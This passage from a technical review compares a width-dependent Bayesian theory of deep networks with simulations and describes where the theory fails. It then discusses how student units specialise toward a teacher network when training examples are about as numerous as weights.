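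By their measure, the theory explained between 95 and 99 per cent of the difference between finite and infinitely wide networks. That measure squares the errors, so a score of 95 per cent still leaves a typical error about 22 per cent as large as that of the infinite-width theory. Even so, this is a substantial success for formulas derived from linear networks. On the random inputs, the curves for finite and infinite ReLU networks crossed at about three hidden layers, and the simulations followed the finite-width curve on both sides of that point. A simple first-order correction for width could not have produced the crossing.

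The theory also held up in some settings far from the original linear calculation:

- On ten classes of clothing images, it came within 5 per cent of the sampled squared test error. With a classification loss, it correctly predicted that adding layers would raise training accuracy and slightly lower test accuracy.
- In convolutional networks, where the kernel can change shape, it predicted much of the change in the mean prediction for individual images. In a ten-class network it overestimated many of these changes.
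- With the output scaled down by a further factor of √N, which forces the hidden layers to change more, it still predicted the test error on cars and planes.

The scaled-down network had a much lower test error than the standard one, and its last hidden layer clearly grouped images by class. Almost all of the improvement came from lower variance, while the bias stayed about the same. Deep linear networks also group examples by label without changing the posterior mean at zero temperature. Visible structure in the hidden layers is therefore weak evidence that the average prediction has improved, even in a nonlinear network.

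*Beyond NNGP* (Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito, 2026) reaches a related conclusion by a different argument. If the outputs shrink and the temperature falls at the right rate as a nonlinear network widens, the posterior selects a kernel that depends on the labels, even in the infinite-width limit. The paper's numerical tests cover only networks with one hidden layer.

Baglioni and colleagues found that their theory fails when there are many layers and more examples than units per layer. On the random inputs, with 2.5 times as many examples as units, the predictions for ReLU networks gradually worsened beyond three hidden layers. The errors for erf networks were smaller, at most 5 to 8 per cent of the test error.

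On the photographs, with the same ratio of examples to units and at least six ReLU layers, the samplers first settled at the predicted training and test errors. They could stay there for millions of updates, so a shorter experiment would have seemed to confirm the linear-style theory. Then both errors dropped sharply to a level that the theory did not predict. Four sampling methods showed this drop, and it became sharper in larger networks, so it doesn't look like an artefact of one method or of small size. Nobody has yet explained it. For these networks, the theory describes a long-lived intermediate state instead of the true posterior.

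### When examples are as numerous as weights

The close agreement may arise largely because the nonlinear networks have too little data to behave very differently from linear ones. In a network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, Li and Sompolinsky's limit corresponds to thousands of training examples, while the first layer alone has a million weights. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) describe the feature learning in this regime as limited. They write that its effect in fully connected Bayesian networks is equivalent to choosing the best regularisation for a fixed kernel.

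Learning from a random teacher network illustrates the objection. Earlier proofs show that this task reduces to a linear one when the number of examples grows only in proportion to the width and the input dimension. If the teacher has one wide layer of ReLU units and the inputs are Gaussian, the best linear approximation to a ReLU accounts for about 73 per cent of its variance. A student network with this little data can learn the linear part of the teacher, but the other 27 per cent acts as noise.

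Barbier and colleagues study networks trained on about as many examples as they have weights. They call feature learning "strong" when the student recovers the teacher's hidden weights. Linear networks can't do this even with unlimited data, because the next layer can undo any invertible mixing of the hidden units. With a nonlinearity applied to each unit separately, the next layer can no longer undo most such mixing. Specialisation, the recovery of individual units, therefore has no counterpart in the linear theory.

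Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, worked out how specialisation happens in networks with one hidden layer. When data are scarce, the student network learns only combinations of the teacher's weights. With enough examples, some of its units start to specialise, aligning with individual units of the teacher. The units with the largest output weights specialise first because they affect the labels most. If all the output weights are equal, nearly all the units specialise together.

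Work on deeper networks finds that specialisation begins in the layers closest to the input and spreads towards the output, and that deeper teachers are harder to learn. The gain over fixed features can be large. In an example with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units, a well-trained network clearly outperformed a random feature model with about three times as many features as the network had weights. The researchers think this regime is closer to current practice, because the most efficient way to train large language models increases the number of weights and the amount of text together.

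These results also idealise the problem, by assuming Gaussian inputs and a student that is given the teacher's architecture and weight distribution. The formulas come partly from the non-rigorous replica method, and they describe the posterior but not how training reaches it.

That last omission matters more here than in the linear theory. Barbier and colleagues started the sampler close to the teacher's weights to show the best achievable error in simulations. In the one-layer study, when the weights could take only two values, samplers with ordinary starting points got stuck before specialising. With Gaussian weights, both a sampler and Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, could specialise, but for some teachers the time they needed grew exponentially with the input dimension. For other teachers the evidence was inconclusive. Where specialisation takes that long, gradient descent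 would end with a solution that generalises worse than a posterior sample, whereas the reverse happened in wide linear networks on low-rank matrix problems.
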